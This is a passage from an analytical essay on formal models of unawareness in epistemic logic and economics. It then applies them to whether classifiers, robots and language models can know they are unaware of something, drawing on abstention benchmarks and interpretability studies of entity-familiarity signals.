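In the usual version, P sorts the states into separate groups. The agent can tell which group the true state is in but cannot tell the states in that group apart. Whenever he doesn't know something, he knows that he doesn't know it, a property called negative introspection. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, he is therefore aware of everything.

The obvious repair is to drop the requirement that P partition the states. Dekel and colleagues try this on a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man had broken into the house, the dog would have barked, and if a strange dog had got in, the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion from the silence. Let *a* be the state with a human intruder, *b* the state with a strange dog and *c* the state with no intruder. Then for Watson, P(*a*) = {*a*} and P(*b*)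 = {*b*}, but P(*c*) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

Watson knows only in *a* that there is a human intruder. In *b* he knows that he doesn't know this, because he can tell that the intruder was a dog. In *c* he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so the definition counts him as unaware of a human intruder, as it should.

But Watson is aware of the event {*c*}, the set of states in which he is unaware of a human intruder. He never knows {*c*}, because in *c* he considers two other states possible. "Watson does not know {*c*}" is therefore true in every state, and in this model he knows whatever is true in every state. So he knows that he doesn't know {*c*}, which makes him aware of {*c*}, and thus of being unaware of a human intruder in particular. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson should know there is *something* he is unaware of, but completely unreasonable that he should be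 aware of which event it is.

They then prove that no other choice of P would help. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, without assuming any particular definition of unawareness. Write ∩ for "and" and ∅ for the empty set, the event that never happens. The proof needs four axioms:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
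- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω. An agent always knows what is true in every state.

Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a survey of the field, fits the argument on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

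Suppose the man is unaware of the regulation. AU introspection implies that he is unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know he is unaware of it. But by KU introspection, "he doesn't know he is unaware of it" is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. He therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. So there is no state in which he is unaware of the regulation, or of anything else.

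Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If the agent still knows whatever follows from what he knows, then being unaware of one thing means knowing nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a small example that avoids this result too, but it violates a very mild extra condition, that an agent who is aware of *p* should at least know that *p* implies *p*. With that condition added, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

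They think the problem is that the states serve as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the agent's. Every state in the analyst's list specifies whether the regulation exists, but the man's own descriptions shouldn't mention it. The standard model also treats any two sentences that are true in the same states as one event, so an agent cannot be aware of one sentence and unaware of the other.

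Some writers think the theorem proves less than its title suggests. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard states can model two of them, though perhaps not the third. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) attributes the problem to necessitation and redefines knowledge so that an agent who is unaware of something no longer knows Ω. This blocks the one-line proof. But the other three axioms still hold in Rathke's model, so by the stronger result the agent either fails to know trivial truths about things he is aware of or is unaware of everything. That seems worse than changing the states.

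### Two models with room for unawareness

Fagin and Halpern had a way round the problem ten years before the theorem appeared. Their 1988 model adds, for each agent and each state, a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent *implicitly* knows a sentence φ if it is true in every state he considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if it is also on his list:

X*φ* = K*φ* ∧ A*φ*

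Here ∧ means "and", X is explicit knowledge, and from now on K is only the implicit kind.

Schipper illustrates this with the owner of a firm and a possible buyer. The shares are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a lawsuit that may reduce their value by $20 but unaware of an innovation that may add $20. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. There are four states, one for each combination, and neither person can rule any of them out. The owner's list contains only sentences about the lawsuit. "There will be a lawsuit or there won't" and "there will be an innovation or there won't" are both true in all four states, so he implicitly knows both, but he explicitly knows only the first. A standard model could not represent this, because both sentences correspond to Ω.

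The list can in principle contain any sentences, for instance those whose truth the agent could work out in a given time. Most later work adds two restrictions. First, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when he is aware of every basic proposition in it. Second, agents know what they are aware of, so an agent's list is the same in every state he considers possible. Schipper notes that the first restriction can fail, since a person may be able to think of each part of a complicated sentence without managing to put them together. With both restrictions, and with states sorted into groups in the usual way, Modica and Rustichini's definition holds again, this time for explicit knowledge.

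The model is poorly suited to describing the situation as the agent sees it, because the owner would become aware of the innovation if he looked at the diagram of the four states.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses states instead of lists of sentences. The states are grouped into sets called spaces, which differ in how much their states can describe and together form a lattice. The firm's case has four spaces: one with four states that describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, one with two states for the lawsuit alone, one with two for the innovation alone, and one with a single state that mentions neither. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space, found by erasing what the poorer space cannot express.

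Whatever the true state in the richest space, the owner considers possible only the two states of the lawsuit space. The innovation is neither true nor false in those states because they can't express it. In both states, the buyer considers possible only the single state that describes neither event. This is how the lattice represents the owner's knowledge that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit.

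All four axioms now hold together with real unawareness. The impossibility proof fails because "not E" covers only the states that can express E and in which E is false, rather than every state outside E. So "he doesn't know that he is unaware of E" is the event made up of all states that can express E, where before it was the whole of Ω. If E is the innovation, the owner doesn't know this event, since the states he considers possible cannot express E. The chain of inclusions therefore ends with U(E) instead of ∅, which shows only that U(E) is contained in itself.

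Halpern and Rêgo compared the lattice with a version of Fagin and Halpern's model that has both restrictions. They found that the two differ mainly in the use of a third truth value, "undefined", and in what counts as a valid formula. For most purposes, one can use whichever is more convenient.

### Something, but not which thing

Both models can describe an agent who is unaware of something, but in their original forms neither can express that the agent *knows* there is something he is unaware of.

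People often know that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family physician who refers a patient to an oncologist. The physician knows that the oncologist is aware of things he isn't, and that some of them could help the patient. He can't know what those things are, because then he would be aware of them.

This last point follows if awareness is built from basic propositions. Suppose agent *i* explicitly knows that he is unaware of *p*, written Xᵢ¬Aᵢ*p*. Explicit knowledge requires awareness of the sentence known, and this sentence contains *p*, so he is aware of *p*. But what he knows must also be true, so he is not aware of *p*. This contradiction arises for every *p*.

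Halpern and Rêgo avoid it by adding variables that range over sentences. The physician's knowledge becomes:

Xᵢ(∃*x* ¬Aᵢ*x*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | the agent |
| Xᵢ( … ) | *i* explicitly knows that … |
| ∃*x* | there is some sentence *x* such that |
| ¬ | not |
| Aᵢ*x* | *i* is aware of *x* |

Read from left to right: agent *i* explicitly knows that there is some sentence of which *i* is not aware.

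In ∃*x* Xᵢ¬Aᵢ*x*, the quantifier comes before the knowledge operator, so the formula means that there is a particular sentence which *i* knows he is unaware of, which is the case just ruled out. When the quantifier comes inside the knowledge operator, the formula means only that *i* knows there is some sentence he is unaware of. Similarly, someone can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who won.

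Halpern and Rêgo also give the example of an investor and a broker who both know that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow. Only the broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list contains no sentence about Amazon, but it contains ∃*x*(A₂*x* ∧ ¬A₁*x*), "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". That sentence is true, so the investor explicitly knows it.

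In this example Halpern and Rêgo stipulate that the sentence is on the investor's list. If an agent's awareness is determined entirely by the basic propositions it is aware of, every agent is aware of ∃*x* ¬Aᵢ*x*, because that sentence contains a variable and no basic propositions. They concede that this is unreasonable for many applications, and offer a weaker restriction under which an agent can be unaware of the sentence. Anyone who applies the logic to a simple machine, such as a detector, will have to decide whether the machine is aware of it.

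Another drawback of this language is that no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether it is valid. *A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) describes a less expressive logic that has such an algorithm and still covers all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples.

### An agent that can never be unsure

The 2006 logic has a more serious flaw, which Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, point out themselves. Under the two usual restrictions, the following is valid, where ∀*x* means "for every sentence *x*":

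¬∀*x* Aᵢ*x* ⇒ Xᵢ¬∀*x* Aᵢ*x*

An agent who is not aware of everything knows that he is not, because the 2006 logic uses the same language in all worlds (Halpern and Rêgo's word for states in this later paper). Suppose *q* is missing from the agent's list. The list is the same in every world he considers possible, and *q* belongs to the language in all of them, so each of those worlds has a sentence he is unaware of. The sentence "there is something I am unaware of" is therefore true in all of them, and since he is automatically aware of that sentence, he explicitly knows it.

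In this logic, an agent who is aware of everything also knows that it is, so no agent can be unsure whether it has overlooked something. The man with the driveway doesn't suspect that he has overlooked anything, yet the logic represents him as certain that he has. It cannot represent the conservationist with her imported moth, who only suspects that she has overlooked something.

Halpern and Rêgo fix this by giving each world *s* its own set of basic propositions, L(*s*). At a world *s*, "every sentence" now means every quantifier-free sentence built from L(*s*). An agent still has the same list in all the worlds he considers possible, but that list may cover the whole language of one world and omit part of the language of another.

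They describe the extra propositions as labels. The agent may consider possible a world whose language contains *q*. In that sense he has a name for something, but he doesn't understand what the name refers to. Swapping *q* for another unused label does not change what he knows or believes.

### Two worlds and an observation

Halpern and Rêgo use two worlds to show how the old principle fails. The language contains only *p* in world *s*, and both *p* and *q* in world *t*. Suppose the agent is the conservationist and *p* is "the moth eats the cactus". The label *q* stands for whatever she has left out, which is in fact the possibility that the moth might become a pest. At first she considers both worlds possible.

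| | World *s* | World *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Basic propositions in the language | *p* | *p*, *q* |
| Basic propositions she is aware of | *p* | *p* |
| ∀*x* A*x* ("I am aware of everything") | true | false |
| ∃*x* ¬A*x* ("there is something I am unaware of") | false | true |

She doesn't know whether she is aware of everything, because this is true in *s* and false in *t*. In the 2006 logic, no agent could be unsure about this. If *t* is the real world, she is unaware of something without knowing it, which makes her a counterexample to the principle above.

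Their example stops here, but we can add an observation. Suppose the conservationist applies for a permit to release the moth and an officer refuses without giving a reason, and she is certain the officer would refuse only because of some danger missing from her list. Nothing is missing in world *s*, so the refusal rules out *s* and leaves *t* as the only world she considers possible.

| Sentence | Before the refusal | After the refusal |
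|---|---|---|
| X(∀*x* A*x*) | false | false |
| X(∃*x* ¬A*x*) | false | true |
| X(¬A*q*) | false | false |

She now explicitly knows that there is something she is unaware of, but she doesn't explicitly know that she is unaware of *q*, because *q* isn't among the propositions she is aware of. Her awareness hasn't grown, so if she redrew her decision table that evening, it would have the same columns as in the morning.

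Her conclusion depends on her certainty about the officer. If he sometimes refuses permits out of general caution, he might have refused in *s* too, so she cannot rule *s* out. She may reasonably be more suspicious than before, but the logic cannot express how much more because it contains no probabilities.

Halpern and Rêgo show that one can often do without the separate lists and say that an agent is aware of a sentence if it has a truth value in every world she considers possible. By that definition, the conservationist would become aware of *q* once only *t* remained, because *q* belongs to the language of *t*, which is clearly wrong. They avoid this by requiring that no label for something an agent is unaware of appear in all the worlds that agent considers possible. To meet this requirement, one can add a third world, *t′*, which has a different label *q′* in place of *q*. Once the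 officer has ruled out *s*, both remaining worlds contain a label for something she is unaware of, but the label differs between them.

This result seems to conflict with Rathke's 2026 theorem that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything. Either one of that theorem's axioms fails in Halpern and Rêgo's models, or knowing everything differs from being aware of everything. The conservationist example gives some support to the second explanation, because she was aware of the question whether the moth eats the cactus but didn't know the answer.

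An agent can also know a lot about the thing she is unaware of. The conservationist might explicitly know that there is something she is unaware of and the officer knows to be true, written ∃*x*(¬A₁*x* ∧ K₂*x*) with her as agent 1 and the officer as agent 2. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that such partial descriptions can become so detailed that people invent a name for the missing concept and add it to their language. They leave it to later research to explain how a language changes.

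In 2009 they also wrote that it was unclear how to capture this kind of knowledge directly in the lattice of state spaces. Schipper's preliminary paper *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (2022) captures it by adding a "domain of discourse" to each state, which may contain statements that the state itself cannot express. In his example, a German hears an Inuit say that "today we got *muruaneq*", a kind of soft deep snow. The German can't tell what would make the statement true or false, but he can tell that it is about something. In Schipper's model, an agent never knows of a specific event that he is unaware of it, as KU introspection requires, but he can still know that there might be some event he is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues thought it plausible to say the same of Watson, and Schipper's model allows it while keeping all the axioms that had caused trouble.

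### Missing objects

Board and Chung independently noticed the flaw in the 2006 logic and also fixed it by letting the worlds differ, but their agents are unaware of objects instead of sentences. Each world has its own set of existing objects, and each agent has a list of the objects he is aware of. An agent is aware of a statement if he is aware of every object it refers to. "There is something I am unaware of" means that some existing object is not on his list.

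In Board and Chung's model, agents can be unaware of objects but not of properties. The model would suit the conservationist if the moth threatened a rare plant that she had never heard of, because she would understand what it is for a moth to eat a plant and be unaware only of the plant itself. It suits her less well if she has never thought of an imported insect becoming a pest. Schipper's survey describes a related logic by Sillari in which agents can be unaware of both objects and properties.

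Board and Chung also prove that if agents always consider it possible that they are unaware of something, they will not trade merely because of differences in what they know or are aware of. Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share for the firm. An owner who has thought only of the lawsuit may be glad to sell, since as far as he can see the price can only fall. But if he asks himself why she wants to buy, he might suspect that she has thought of something he hasn't, and he can turn the offer down without thinking of the innovation himself.

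## Does a flag amount to awareness of being unaware?

The owner of the firm turns down an offer because he suspects that he has overlooked something, whereas a detector that flags a photograph of an airplane only outputs one bit. Nobody seems to have argued in print that such a bit amounts to awareness of unawareness, though the detection literature is large and someone may have. The nearest statements come from research on uncertainty in machine learning. *probly* (2026) describes an input from a never-seen distribution as "the prototypical case of ignorance", and uses OOD detection to compare how well different methods measure a model's lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that "know when they do not know", uses detection as a test similarly. Both works treat ignorance as a kind of uncertainty, which leaves open whether a flag has anything to do with missing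 concepts.

### Four tests for a machine

Halpern and Rêgo's models and Schipper's suggest four tests that a machine's internal state would have to pass. The tests are this report's inference, as neither work lists them or discusses detectors.

- Content: the state represents that something lies outside the agent's model. In the formula Xᵢ(∃*x* ¬Aᵢ*x*), the agent knows that its own list is incomplete. Doubt about which item on the list is true does not count.
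- No instance: the agent has not conceived of the missing possibility itself. If it has, its awareness has already grown.
- Use: the part of the system that chooses actions can reason with the state.
- Reliability: the state goes together with something really being missing, often enough to count as knowledge or at least to raise the probability.

The use test comes from the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge. Halpern and Rêgo remark that agents have no access to what they know only implicitly, and a signal that no decision can use is at best implicit knowledge. Schipper reaches a similar idea from economics. He derives a person's beliefs about novelty from her choices, so the beliefs can be read as bets, and he cites proposals by Kochov and by Piermont for detecting awareness of unawareness from choices too. This method can't be applied to flags that don't affect anything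 the system does.

An agent can only know what is true, so a flag that is right 14% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, doesn't amount to knowledge. The flag can still support a suspicion, which is all the conservationist had before the officer refused her permit.

Even a doorbell passes the no-instance test, since it has not conceived of anything. The test is interesting only for systems that do reasonably well on the other three tests.

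### A threshold and a planner

Engineers can build flags into a system in many ways. The table applies the tests to three of them, and the reasons follow.

| Design | Content | No instance | Use | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a classifier's confidence | No | Yes | No, unless something else reads the flag | Raised probability |
| Open-set classifier whose "unknown" output feeds a planner | Partly | Yes | Yes | Raised probability |
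| Language model that writes that it does not recognise something | Yes, on the face of it | Yes, if having a name is not having a concept | Differs between models | Differs between models and topics |

If the cat-and-dog classifier with a threshold of 0.7 gives a picture probabilities of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", the detector flags the picture, but the classifier still gives no weight to "neither". As Li and colleagues argue, this is uncertainty about which label to apply, and a photograph of a cat next to a dog could produce the same numbers. The design therefore fails the content test.

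It probably fails the use test as well, because reasoning with a flag means at least weighing it against other considerations, such as the consequences of stopping. If the flag only goes into a log file, the classifier carries on as before. If engineers add a rule that stops the system at every flag, the system still does no weighing. It acts like a fuse, which cuts the current when something is wrong, and few people would say that a fuse is aware of a fault.

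An open-set classifier connected to a planner can pass the use test. Suppose a delivery robot labels objects in its path "pedestrian", "car", "litter" or "unknown". The planner receives a probability for each label and chooses between driving on, driving round and waiting. When "unknown" gets a high probability, the robot drives round if the road is clear and otherwise waits. The design passes because the flag enters the decision in the same way as the other labels.

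The content of the "unknown" label is less clear. The planner treats it as "none of the other three", but the classifier learned it from examples. If the engineers used shopping trolleys and traffic cones, the label may track resemblance to those objects, just as the network that Li and colleagues trained on cups and skyscrapers did poorly on hamsters. The robot might then call a wheelie bin "unknown" and a goat "pedestrian". In that case, the label's content is narrower than the planner's use of it requires. More varied examples would reduce the mismatch.

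### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model can express the right content more plainly than any other design, by writing "I don't know of any player with that name". But a model could also end every answer with "there may be something I have not considered", which would nearly always be true but give no information about the question at hand. We therefore have to check whether such sentences appear when they should, and what inside the model produces them.

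*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail. Abstaining could mean writing "I don't know", asking for clarification or pointing out the false premise. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

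Performance ranged from near-perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost no abstention on a set of medical questions. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made things worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on mathematics problems, which such training targets. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and they expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped a good deal, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

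Those models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *SAGE-QA* (2026) has newer figures for one narrow task, answering 10,000 reading questions, some with passages that don't contain the answer. On questions labeled unanswerable, frontier models, including Claude and Gemini, still answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the time. Open-weight models without extra training did so 28.9% to 51.1% of the time, and fine-tuning reduced both their unwarranted answers and their needless abstentions. Gemini matched the expected answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude but also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones, which is some sign of a trade-off.

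Most of these questions, though, are about uncertainty rather than unawareness. In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that answers with a number has failed badly, but it has the concept of weight and lacks only the value, just as the walker with the umbrella lacks tomorrow's weather. The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence on the content test, but they are good evidence on the use test, because they measure whether a gap in the model's information affects what it does.

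### Signals that do not reach the answer

When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have no internal signal that distinguishes the question from an answerable one, or it may have such a signal and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) favours the second explanation for reasoning models, which register internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

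Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced this failure in more detail. Before a language model writes the first word of its answer, it computes a raw score *z* for every word it could start with. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words:

Δ(*x*) = *z*_commit(*x*) − *z*_abstain(*x*)

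A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25, so the best answering word was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining word.

They measured Δ in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with no definitive answer, passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions that lacked a supporting document. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81.1%, so the models carried information about the difference. But Δ still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The sign of Δ matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

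Nguyen and colleagues switched parts of each network on and off and found that a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, drives the decision to answer or abstain. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and the later ones that favour abstaining are often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that has already built up. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, which is roughly the effect of moving a threshold.

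Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the components one by one and make the decision. This raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The models already had the information but made poor use of it. By the use test, much of what they "know" about unanswerable questions is only implicit.

### Unfamiliar names

Questions about people and things a model has never come across are closer to unawareness. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, to look for features that distinguish the two groups.

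They found one feature that was active almost only on known entities and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The second responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*. It was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, which are about as close to real novelties as such a test can get. The features worked for all four kinds of entity, so they are more general than, say, a detector of odd surnames.

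The "unknown" feature affects behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the network's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the network attend to the name, so they retrieve fewer facts about it.

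The signal affects whether the model declines to answer, which looks like a pass on the use test, but it barely affects whether the model says it knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." (Wilson Brown does not exist.) For unknown entities in general, the model still leaned towards "yes". If a person declined to discuss Wilson Brown because he had never heard of him, but said "yes" when asked whether he knew him, we would be unsure what he was aware of.

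Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found an even sharper split between models. He collected the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and invented 240 plausible ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a simple classifier that read the network's activity just before the model answered distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 85.9% to 93.4%. Some of that may reflect spelling, because a classifier that saw only the letters reached 78.6%.

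He then checked 1,600 answers from each of the four models for refusals. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never refused, even though Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities and so had many occasions to refuse. Only Gemma-4-12B refused, in 246 of 400 answers about invented names and 533 of 1,200 about real ones. A refusal was only about 1.4 times as likely for an invented name as for a real one. This ratio may understate how well refusals track unfamiliarity, because many of the real people are obscure and may also have been unfamiliar to the model. But Gemma also refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people and 3% of the time for cities, which suggests a general tendency to refuse biographies in addition to any signal of unfamiliarity.

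Brzezinka changed Gemma's refusals by pushing the network's activity along a single "familiarity" direction. Pushing one way raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. This is good evidence that familiarity *can* drive refusal in that model, but, as Brzezinka notes, it doesn't quite establish that the same pathway drives refusal when nobody intervenes.

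Familiarity also differs from correctness. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study of the Bielik models, found that signals of familiarity with an entity diverge from the factual reliability of the answer. A model may recognise a name but have no useful information about it. The reliability test must therefore specify what the flag is meant to detect, with separate checks for unfamiliar names and wrong answers.

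The no-instance test raises a puzzle here. In the sentence-based logic, an agent cannot explicitly know that it is unaware of a particular *q*, yet a model seems able to know that it doesn't recognise Wilson Brown. The user supplied the name, and the model can repeat it without knowing anything about the person. If being able to use a name counts as awareness, the model is aware of Wilson Brown and merely uncertain about him. But if awareness requires a concept with some content, the model is aware only of a label and not of what it stands for. The second reading seems better, because it also fits the German who could repeat *muruaneq* without understanding it.

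### Is a foreseen catch-all still unawareness?

The case for counting a flag as awareness of unawareness starts from the refused permit. The refusal was a single bit, and it made the conservationist aware that her list was incomplete. A flag can do much the same for the delivery robot by moving probability from the three named labels to "unknown", which serves as a catch-all. If one bit was enough for her, it seems that one bit should also be enough for the robot.

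The refusal meant something to her because she already had the idea that her list might be incomplete, and a belief about when the officer refuses permits. A bare threshold has neither. The robot's planner has a crude version of both in its "unknown" column and the probability it assigns to that output when the object is none of the other three. So the argument has some force for the planner but very little for the threshold.

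But one can object that the planner's catch-all involves only uncertainty about a possibility the designer foresaw, and no unawareness. An engineer wrote "unknown" into the table before the robot left the factory. When a goat turns up, the robot shifts probability towards a column that was there from the start, as the walker did with "rain" when she saw the clouds. On this view, novelty is one more state that may or may not occur.

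The objection describes the mechanism correctly, but the same description fits the conservationist, since the refusal only settled a question she had already asked herself. In the later logic of Halpern and Rêgo, an uncertain agent becomes aware of being unaware by settling that question with "yes, something is missing".

She and the engineer both foresaw that something might be missing, but neither foresaw what it would be. The objection does show that a flag is not awareness growth, because the robot has no new column after the flag. It also shows that the engineer could have decided in advance what the robot should do when it gets a flag. But the flag can still make the robot aware, in the functional sense, that something is missing.

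The objection is much stronger when the catch-all is narrower than its name. Suppose the engineer gives every "unknown" object the size and speed of a shopping trolley so that the planner has something to calculate with. The column then describes only trolleys. Even a well-made catch-all has a limited scope, because "unknown" covers only things in the robot's path that are not pedestrians, cars or litter. It doesn't cover the possibility that children have learned to stop the robot by standing in front of it, since the robot will correctly label each child "pedestrian". Limiting the catch-all to objects in the robot's path makes Steele and Stefánsson's doubt about whether "everything else" makes sense less worrying, but it also means the catch-all covers less of what the robot is unaware of.

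### Strange data and missing concepts

Another objection is that a flag concerns the training data, whereas unawareness concerns an agent's concepts. A flag can occur without unawareness, as with the cartoon cat, which has a label on the list, and unawareness can occur without a flag, as with the Denison barb, which has none. According to Li and colleagues, most flags do not even track whether an input comes from the training distribution, which would widen the gap between flags and unawareness.

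When a new class appears, such as an airplane, the data is strange and the system has no label for it. A cartoon cat is also strange data, but the system already has the label "cat", and the flag alone does not show which case has occurred.

A better reply is that evidence need not be about the thing it is evidence for. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, but someone who hears it can reasonably believe there is a fire because she knows roughly how often such particles come from a fire and how often from burnt toast. Similarly, a system could contain an estimate of how often its flags coincide with a missing concept. If engineers found, for instance, that 8% of flagged inputs belonged to no class on the system's list, compared with 0.1% of unflagged inputs, a planner with those two numbers could treat a flag as evidence that the list is incomplete.

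This reply works only if something in the system makes the inference. The objection therefore defeats the bare threshold, which has no such part. Other designs need a component that infers from flags, with rough accuracy, that a concept is missing. It is an open question how to estimate those rates for kinds of novelty that nobody has encountered.

### Pointing at a thing without a concept for it

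The objections so far have all been that a flag gives too little, but in one respect it gives more than awareness of unawareness requires, because it picks out a particular input. The physician who refers a patient to an oncologist knows there is something he hasn't conceived of but can't point to it, whereas someone who looks at a flagged photograph can say "*this* is something I have no word for".

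Schipper formalizes such pointing. In his model, an agent draws objects one at a time, with no prior concept of any of them. She can still reason about "the object in period 3", or about whether the object in period 5 will be the same one again. Schipper describes such objects as "stripped of their concepts" and labels them by when they first occurred. The agent cannot form a belief about goats, but she can form one about whether the next object will be new and whether it will appear again.

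In his model, an agent also counts as aware of any object she has drawn. By that standard, the robot is aware of a flagged goat, even though it cannot classify the animal. This makes it harder to call the flag awareness of unawareness.

Board and Chung's distinction between objects and properties helps to sort this out. After the flag, the robot may be aware of the object and still unaware of a property that it has, that of being a goat, as Sillari's logic allows. If *a* is the object in front of the robot and *F* ranges over properties, the robot's state would be:

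X(∃*F*(*F*(*a*) ∧ ¬A*F*))

That is, the robot explicitly knows that *a* has some property of which it is unaware. This is stronger than knowing that *some* property is missing from its list, because the robot also knows which object has the missing property. It still passes the no-instance test, since the robot has an instance of the property but no concept of it. The formula is adapted for this case and does not come from Board and Chung or Sillari.

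Because the system can point to the input it flagged, it can save the image, send it to a person who knows what goats are, or take another picture from a different angle. The physician can do none of these things with a treatment he has never thought of, although he can refer the patient. But to reason as Schipper's agent does, a system must also recognise the same object or kind when it appears again. A score does not make this possible, since a goat and a paddling pool may both score 0.2, and the detector will flag both without indicating that they differ. Saving the features of each flagged input would be a first step towards recognising it later.

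A flag can also point to the wrong thing. Most flags in the earlier worked example were false alarms, so reading a flag as "this is something I have no word for" would usually be wrong. Even a correct flag may not point to the possibility that matters. When the first moth settles on a native plant, the camera on the test plot may flag the picture because the leaf looks unfamiliar. The conservationist could learn the plant's name and still not think of the moth becoming a pest. Her table lacked a consequence of releasing the moth, and no label for anything in the photograph would supply it.

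### Whose awareness?

Specifying who or what is supposed to be aware resolves much of the disagreement. The detector alone is a poor candidate because it does not represent a list of concepts or choose anything.

The designer is in a different position, and people can easily mistake her knowledge for the system's. She knows that the classifier has only two labels, and she knows what an airplane is. When she sees the flag and looks at the picture, she learns that the classifier lacks a label that she has. With the system as agent 1 and the designer as agent 2, she knows that ∃*x* ¬A₁*x*, and she can usually say what *x* is. She knows of somebody else's unawareness, as the buyer does when he knows that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation. Even if the manual states that a flag means "an unfamiliar class", the system has only the bit and not that explanation.

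For the whole system, the answer depends on how its parts connect. The three models that never refused had much the same kind of internal signal as the one that did, but Brzezinka found no sign that the signal affected whether they answered. He suggests attaching a classifier that reads the signal and sends questions about unfamiliar names to a document search before the model writes anything. The language model would be unchanged, but the larger system, including the classifier and search, would pass the use test that the model alone fails. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained is a similar example for unanswerable questions.

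A robot with a planner, or a language model that uses its signal of unfamiliarity in making decisions, can have awareness of unawareness, but only for the kinds of thing the catch-all covers. This awareness is usually closer to suspicion than to knowledge. It is awareness in Steele and Stefánsson's sense of what can enter a decision, and it implies nothing about inner experience.

Sometimes the designer does not recognise the flagged thing either. If a detector had flagged the Denison barb and the annotators had looked again, they might have seen only a small fish that was clearly not an electric ray. They would then have had the same reason as the system to think their own list of fish was incomplete.

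## How can an agent assign probabilities to what it cannot describe?

Annotators who have just found one fish missing from their list may suspect that others are missing too. They can't assign a probability to a species they have never heard of, but, like the agent in Schipper's model, they can assign one to the next fish being new. The model gives a formula for that probability, which the earlier calculation about flags assumed to be 1%.

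### Patterns without names

Schipper's agent draws objects and records only which draws produced the same kind. After two draws, the record is either "same" or "different". After three, there are five possible records: all the same, all different, or one of the three ways for two draws to match and one to differ. Each record is a partition of the sampling times, meaning it groups the draws by kind. The agent can assign probabilities to all five records before she sees any objects.

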